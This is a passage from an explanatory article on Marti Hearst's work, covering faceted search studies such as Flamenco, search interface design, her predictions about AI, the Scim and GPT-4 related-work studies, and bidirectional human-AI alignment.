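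Hearst's Flamenco project at Berkeley designed and tested interfaces of this kind. Its best-known study, *Faceted Metadata for Image Search and Browsing* (Yee, Swearingen and colleagues, 2003), used about 35,000 images from the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco. The museums' records covered artists, dates and materials but had few categories for what the pictures showed. The researchers created these categories semi-automatically. They looked up words from the written descriptions in WordNet and used its broader terms as categories. About a quarter of the participants commented on a confusing or misfiled label.

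The 32 participants were art history students or had recently taken art courses. Each used both Flamenco and a comparison system modelled on Google Image Search, and half started with Flamenco. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also gave the comparison system links from each image to its categories. They called the systems "Denali" and "Shasta" and explained only the rules for typing keywords.

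On each system, participants did two free searches and two set tasks. In one set task, they first had to find every woodcut made in the United States, or every aquatint made in France. In the other, they looked for images to compare in an essay, such as works by artists from two countries showing conflict between peoples.

| | Comparison system | Flamenco |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the U.S. woodcuts | 21% | 77% |
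| Found all the French aquatints | 57% | 81% |
| Searches with no results, set tasks | 82 | 26 |
| Preferred overall | 2 people | 29 people |
| Preferred for finding images of roses | 15 people | 16 people |
| Average wait per step, first set task | 0.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Flamenco was slow because it had to calculate the counts. More than half of the participants complained about this, and one said, "At this point, I would go to a different search engine." They also took longer to do the set tasks, about 12 minutes compared with 9½ for the first, although the delays and some system crashes probably explain part of that. Many still preferred Flamenco, but for a simple search, such as one for roses, participants were evenly split.

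The success rates are a little less impressive than they look. The woodcut and aquatint tasks matched categories visible on Flamenco's first page, and some people missed images on the other system because they typed only the singular or only the plural. In their free searches, participants combined facets only 19 percent of the time, and the images they saved from the two systems got almost the same ratings for usefulness. The study shows that these students liked browsing by facets and could do it without training, but it is weaker evidence that they found better pictures.

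### Did Flamenco invent faceted search?

Hearst traces the main ideas behind Flamenco to the librarian S. R. Ranganathan, whose "colon classification" of 1933 described each item by several classes. In the 1980s, Marcia Bates argued for faceted library catalogues, though for text-only terminals.

Yee and colleagues name a 1992 system by Garber and Grunes, for art directors choosing pictures, as the closest to their own. It let people select several category labels but didn't show a hierarchy or counts. By 1997, Pollitt's HIBROWSE let people navigate facets on screen. The counts beside each category came from work by Plaisant and colleagues on "query previews".

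Commercial sites were probably experimenting too. Peter Merholz, a designer who blogged about a talk by Hearst on Flamenco, wrote that users of the recipe site Epicurious preferred its "enhanced search" to its simple one. He saw Flamenco as confirming that people searching for images had the same preference.

The approach predated Flamenco, whose contribution was to combine facets, counts and keyword search in one design, test it on likely users and promote it. In UXmatters' *Faceted Metadata for Information Architecture and Search* (2006), the reviewer of a course on these methods similarly judged that the ideas weren't new but together gave designers a reproducible method based on research. In 2009, Hearst described faceted navigation as the standard way to combine browsing and search on information-rich websites, with examples including the computer maker Dell and the health site WebMD.

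### *Search User Interfaces*

Hearst brought this research together in *Search User Interfaces* (2009), which Cambridge University Press lets anyone read online for free. Some of its twelve chapters follow the search process, from typing a query to viewing the results and trying again. Others cover how to evaluate an interface, theories of how people look for information, personalization, visualization and future trends.

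SIGCHI describes Hearst's *Search User Interfaces* (Cambridge University Press) as the first academic book on its topic, but this isn't strong evidence that it was first, because honorees often supply such biographies themselves. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Stuart Card wrote that "there is no book like it", though he worked at PARC, Hearst's old laboratory.

One of the main findings of Hearst's *The Design of Search User Interfaces* (2009) is that simple designs are hard to improve on. Hearst compares an Infoseek results page from 1997 with a Google one from 2007, and little had changed. People search in order to do something else, so they have little patience for learning an interface. The additions that did help were mostly small, such as highlighting the query words in the results.

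Elaborate visual displays mostly failed. Hearst discusses dozens of them, including maps, networks and three-dimensional landscapes of documents. She mentions that Chen and Yu combined six studies and found no significant overall benefit from visualization, though people did better with simpler displays than with complex ones.

Hearst's explanation begins with the fact that words, unlike years, have no natural order. A line chart of fuel economy by year can show a trend, but with car names along the axis instead, its peaks and valleys would mean nothing. Maps of documents have a similar problem, because their directions don't correspond to anything a reader would recognize. Many displays also replace titles with dots or icons, although people have to read some text to know what a document is about, and they can't read while studying a picture.

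Chen and colleagues compared Yahoo's directory with a map that arranged the same entertainment pages into labelled regions, and people had much more trouble finding a page again on the map. Of the 14 people who started in the directory and found a page that interested them, only two could find it again on the map. Of the 11 who started on the map and found one, eight could find it again in the directory.

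Hearst counted her own Cat-a-Cone among the failures. She and Karadi had built it in 1997 to show categories as a three-dimensional tree and web pages as a book. She later thought this was probably not the best approach, since other researchers' tests had found 3D displays no better than flat ones or plain text, and often worse. Pictures could still help when they were part of the content. BioText, a search system for bioscience articles that Hearst worked on, shows figures from the articles among the results, and she reports that it did well in user tests. She also thought visualization was more useful to specialists analyzing text than to people doing ordinary searches.

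In the book, Hearst is also careful about evidence that supports her own recommendations. Dumais and colleagues had found that people located pages much faster when the system grouped results by category. Hearst points out that the researchers had chosen unusually vague queries, such as "giants" for the band They Might Be Giants. She thinks much of the advantage might disappear with realistic queries.

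### Predictions about search

In *Emerging Trends in Search Interfaces* (2009), Hearst expected four things to become more important: searching on phones, searching for images and video, searching with other people, and queries that mixed natural language with commands. She developed these ideas in *'Natural' Search User Interfaces* (2011), where she predicted that people would talk to their devices instead of typing, watch video instead of reading, and use technology together instead of alone. In a June 2011 keynote, *Emerging Trends in Search User Interfaces*, she explained that she expected more speech because phones were everywhere, were made for talking and were awkward to type on.

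Conversational AI search in 2026 best fits the prediction about natural language. People can ask a chatbot a full question, get an answer written from several web pages and ask a follow-up, which goes further than the mixture of language and commands that Hearst described in 2009. They can also speak their questions, although typing remains common. The prediction about video fits less well, since chatbots usually answer in text.

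The prediction about social search has turned out differently. The 2011 article has sections on searching in groups, asking other people questions and crowdsourcing. A chatbot user typically asks alone and gets the answer from a program, even if it learned from what other people wrote.

Conversational search also makes Hearst's 1994 complaint relevant again. A ranked list at least shows the other candidates. A written answer may link to a few sources, but the reader usually can't see why the system chose them or which others it left out.

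## What has Hearst said and done about artificial intelligence?

Hearst studied artificial intelligence in graduate school, when most people working on language were trying to write knowledge about the world into their programs by hand. For its annual question in 2008, the website Edge asked scientists and other writers what they had changed their minds about. Hearst answered that she no longer believed the claim she used as her title, *Computational Analysis of Language Requires Understanding Language* (Hearst, 2008).

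Researchers who wanted a program to follow a story about a restaurant used to type in facts such as that a waiter brings menus and takes the order to the kitchen. Then large amounts of text came online, and very simple programs began to do things that had looked hard. Sibun and Reynar, for example, identified the language of a text by counting how often pairs of characters occurred together. Given about a sentence of text, their program chose correctly among 18 languages 99 percent of the time.

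A harder case is the difference between a "student protest" and a "war protest". People know that students hold student protests but wars don't hold war protests because they know what a war is. Hearst's doctoral student Preslav Nakov found that a program could often identify the relationship by reversing the two nouns and counting the verbs that came between them on the web. For student protests these included "involve" and "galvanize", and for war protests "spread by" and "catalyzed by". The method resembles the phrase templates of 1992. Hearst drew the general lesson that simple statistics over a very large text collection can beat much more elaborate programs.

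### eGaia

In *eGaia*, her answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think, Hearst (2015) predicted that a world of "omniscient instrumentation and automation" would arrive long before anyone built "a stand-alone sentient brain", if anyone ever did. In this world, which she called eGaia, sensors everywhere would anticipate what people needed. Machines would clean buildings and drive vehicles, and tiny flying sensors would even spy through windows. Implants would monitor the body, and brain-machine interfaces would eventually connect people seamlessly to the network. She thought eGaia had partly arrived already. Copenhagen was getting streetlights that would turn on only when they sensed a cyclist, and the same sensors might later signal when the road needed salt or alert the authorities to suspicious behavior.

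She expected the sentient brain to take longer because she thought recent progress had not come from breakthroughs in understanding human cognition, or even from significantly different algorithms. Speech recognition had improved enormously, but she credited this largely to huge amounts of data, storage and fast networks. Programs that processed language had improved by "mimicking what people do, not understanding or even simulating it".

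The predicted order has held so far. Nobody has shown that any AI system is sentient, meaning it has experiences, and researchers have no agreed test for sentience. Meanwhile, doorbell cameras and camera drones are now common, and driverless taxis run in some cities, although brain-machine interfaces remain mostly experimental.

Hearst's prediction was about sentience, and a system can be very capable without feeling anything. General-purpose language models now write software and solve research problems, mainly because they were trained on text in data centers, and sensors in the streets contributed little. This doesn't contradict her prediction. But she offered only two possibilities, networked sensors and a sentient brain, and left out capable models trained on text, which have probably mattered most.

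Her explanation of progress was partly right. She was right about data and imitation, since developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. She was also right that this did not require a theory of human cognition. But she underrated algorithms. Neural networks with many layers had already produced much of the improvement in speech recognition when she wrote, and current language models depend on the transformer, a network design from 2017.

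"Mimicking" also describes current models less well. Developers now train them partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and models have solved problems that no person had solved, so they can't have copied those solutions. Hearst's 2015 description no longer fits if understanding means using knowledge correctly in new situations, but the question is still open if understanding requires experience.

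### Did the view change?

Hearst seems to have become more impressed by what AI programs could do, but not much more willing to believe that they think. The abstract of her 2021 talk at Microsoft, *Research talk* (Hearst, 2021), describes the advances of the previous five to ten years as "head-spinning". The abstract refers to her in the third person, so the organizers may have chosen the word. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, she was a guest on TWIML AI's podcast episode *Are LLMs Overhyped or Underappreciated?* (2023). According to the episode summary, she was skeptical that language models truly have cognition. She and the host also discussed how useful the models were and how they might spread misinformation.

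In the abstract of a 2024 tutorial, Hearst, Diyi Yang and Sherry Wu write that language models can "comprehend" text, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 essay. But the three wrote the abstract together, so the word may not be Hearst's, and computer scientists often use it loosely.

An experiment from Hearst's own group gives a reason for caution about such words. The abstract is in *Marti A. Hearst*, the ACL's listing of her papers. In the Shuffle Test, a program has to tell a real text from a copy with its sentences scrambled, which is supposed to measure whether it can recognize coherence. In 2021 Laban, Hearst and two colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on this task, and it scored 97.8 percent. They doubted that the score had much to do with coherence, so they tested models without the special training and shuffled whole blocks of sentences. As the blocks got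 longer, people still scored about 95 percent, while the models fell from 94 to 78 percent. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is now more useful as a warning about tests than as a measure of what AI can do.

Hearst's Edge answers from the years between are about media. Isegoria's *The Decline of Text* (2009) quotes her suspicion that video would leave the written word to "specialists (such as lawyers) and hobbyists". A reply on a University of Texas blog, *text in decline* (2009), argued that the real bottleneck was the keyboard. In her 2010 answer, about the social web, Hearst acknowledged that mass participation had brought more false information, but she disagreed with those who thought this ruined the web: "It's what happens when everyone is there."

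### Help for readers and writers

Much of Hearst's research on AI concerns programs that help people with language tasks. At the ACL's 2015 conference, she gave a talk called "Can Natural Language Processing Become Natural Language Coaching?" Several of her later projects fit this idea of coaching. In 2019, she, Orianna Demasi and Benjamin Recht began work on a chatbot that simulates a person in crisis, which they intended to help trainee counselors practice without putting anyone at risk, not to replace counselors. A year later, she and two colleagues paid people to play students and tutors so they could collect conversations from which a tutoring program could learn when to give a hint and when to ask a question.

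Other projects were for readers, including a 2021 program that rewrote news articles in simpler language. It helped people finish a comprehension task 18 percent faster on average, with no loss of accuracy. In 2022 Laban, Hearst and two others published SummaC, a method for catching summaries that contradict the original document. Its balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent, where guessing would give 50, was the best result at the time, but the method still missed many errors.

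Scim avoids that problem by leaving the author's text in place. Fok, Kambhamettu and six colleagues, including Hearst, built it for researchers who need to skim scientific papers (*Scim*, 2022). The program highlights sentences in four colors, one each for the paper's objectives, novelty, methods and results. Marks in the scrollbar show where each kind occurs, much as TileBars showed where query words fell, though Fok and colleagues credit other tools for the idea.

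Scim uses a small language model to choose which sentences to highlight. The researchers trained it on about 606,000 sentences from 3,051 papers, labeled roughly by simple rules, for example that a sentence containing "novel" or "propose" is probably about novelty. On 20 test papers, the model's choices matched those of human annotators with an F-score of 0.53, while the annotators matched one another at 0.73. Readers in early trials felt uneasy about long passages with no highlights, so Scim spreads them out to roughly one per paragraph, which means a highlight doesn't always mark one of the paper's most important sentences.

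In a lab study, 19 people with experience with papers on language processing answered multiple-choice questions about papers they had not seen. They used Scim for half the questions and an ordinary document reader for the other half.

| | Scim | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the answer was in a highlight | 93.8 seconds | 127.3 seconds |
| Time when it was not | 94.8 seconds | 108.0 seconds |
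| Average time overall | 94.3 seconds | 117.7 seconds |
| Right on the first try | 80% | 76% |

The overall time saving of about 20 percent was statistically significant, but it came mostly from questions whose answers Scim had highlighted. When the answer was elsewhere, the difference in time was not significant, and neither was the overall difference in accuracy. Fok and colleagues noticed that some participants searched for keywords instead of skimming, so the study may be better evidence that Scim helps people find facts than that it helps them get the gist of a paper.

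Twelve students then used Scim for nine days and kept a diary. In 74 of 105 entries they reported that the highlights had helped, especially with dense passages and unfamiliar topics. They also complained that highlighted sentences often made little sense without the ones around them, and that Scim might pick out one item from a list of contributions and ignore the rest. Fok and colleagues worried that people who have highlights may pay less attention, or skim papers they would otherwise have read properly. A diary study this short can't show whether that happens. Semantic Reader, a free program for reading research papers, has since adopted the highlights.

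### GPT-4 and the literature review

*Shallow Synthesis of Knowledge in GPT-Generated Texts* (Martin-Boyle, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-4 writes the "related work" section of a research paper, which explains how earlier studies bear on the new one. Hearst was the third of four authors. The researchers removed this section from ten award-winning papers from the ACL's 2023 conference, then gave GPT-4 the rest of each paper and the abstracts of the works that the section had cited. The model, in the version available in October 2023, sorted the works into groups and wrote a paragraph on each group. For a second set of texts, one of the researchers rearranged the groups and edited GPT-4's draft, which took between 40 minutes and two and a half hours per paper.

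To measure synthesis, the researchers counted a link between two works whenever the text cited both in the same sentence.

| Average per paper | Original authors | GPT-4 with a human editor | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between cited works | 48.3 | 38.5 | 12.3 |
| Links per cited work | 3.23 | 2.69 | 0.70 |
| Share of possible links | 14% | 13% | 2% |

GPT-4 alone tended to cover the works one at a time. The edited texts did not differ significantly from the originals, but a comparison of only ten papers could easily miss a moderate difference.

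Links are a rough measure of synthesis. A sentence that ends with six citations creates 15 links even if it doesn't explain how the works are related, while a careful comparison spread over two sentences may create none. The model could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the researchers had to give it the abstracts one group at a time. Current models can process all of the cited papers together, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would write.

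Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommended that writing tools not draft text independently of the author. One reason is that researchers come to understand a field partly by writing about it, and even a better draft from a machine would not give them that understanding.

In 2025, Hearst published a journal article with Chase Stokes and Clara Hu on writing in the early stages of designing a chart. That year she also taught an ACL tutorial with four colleagues on how people and AI can best work together.

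### Bidirectional alignment

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, without harmful side effects. In April 2025 Hearst and ten co-authors published *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a discussion session at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They objected that most alignment research focuses on the AI, treats alignment as static, and only tries to fit the machine to people. In their view, this neglects how people and AI systems change as they interact.

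Hua Shen, the lead author, had already defined the two directions with a different group in a review of more than 400 papers, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). Four of the eleven CHI authors worked on the review, but Hearst did not.

"Aligning AI to humans" means training, steering and customizing a system according to what people specify. For example, a developer might ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a model to give more answers like the preferred ones.

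"Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people adapt to AI and helping them understand, criticize and work with it. For example, one reader in the Scim diaries learned over two weeks to trust the highlights for objectives, to go straight to those for results, and to open the side panel at the start instead of at the end. A reader who also learned to check for list items, which Scim tends to skip, would have adapted even better.

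The main argument for including the human side is that people's preferences change, partly because they use AI, so a system that fits what people want today may not fit later. Shen and colleagues also want people to be able to recognize and stop risky behavior in a system already in use, because tests before release can't reveal everything.

Using "alignment" in this wider sense has a drawback, though. In the narrower sense, alignment concerns the danger that people might build a machine they can't effectively interfere with and give it a purpose they don't really want. The review traces this danger back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Teaching users to work well with a system does not remove it. If such teaching also counts as alignment, a company could report progress on alignment while its models' aims stayed the same. "Aligning humans to AI" also sounds as if people should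 make up for the machine's faults.

The review addresses the complaint about faults well, since its definition includes criticizing AI and it keeps all the conventional work on AI systems. Its list of challenges even includes existential risk, the possibility that badly aligned AI could threaten humanity. It addresses the worry about progress reports less well, but researchers could deal with that by always stating which direction they mean.

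The CHI paper was a plan for research and did not report an experiment. Its aims were to map the new area, propose goals and challenges for it, and bring together people from HCI, AI and the social sciences. That same week Hearst was among the fifteen organizers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' description of the workshop, concentrated on training methods that would let a system keep adjusting as people's values change.

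Others have since continued the project without Hearst as a co-author, in the version of the review that appeared at the NeurIPS conference, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), and in the proposal for a follow-up workshop at CHI 2026, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025).

It is therefore hard to tell how far the alignment texts express Hearst's personal views. The Edge answers are hers alone, and in them she takes no position on whether AI could cause human extinction or how governments should regulate it. The summary of the 2023 podcast doesn't attribute a position on these questions to her either. Its closest statement is that she and the host discussed the need for specialized research to make sure language models are safe and appropriate for specific uses.
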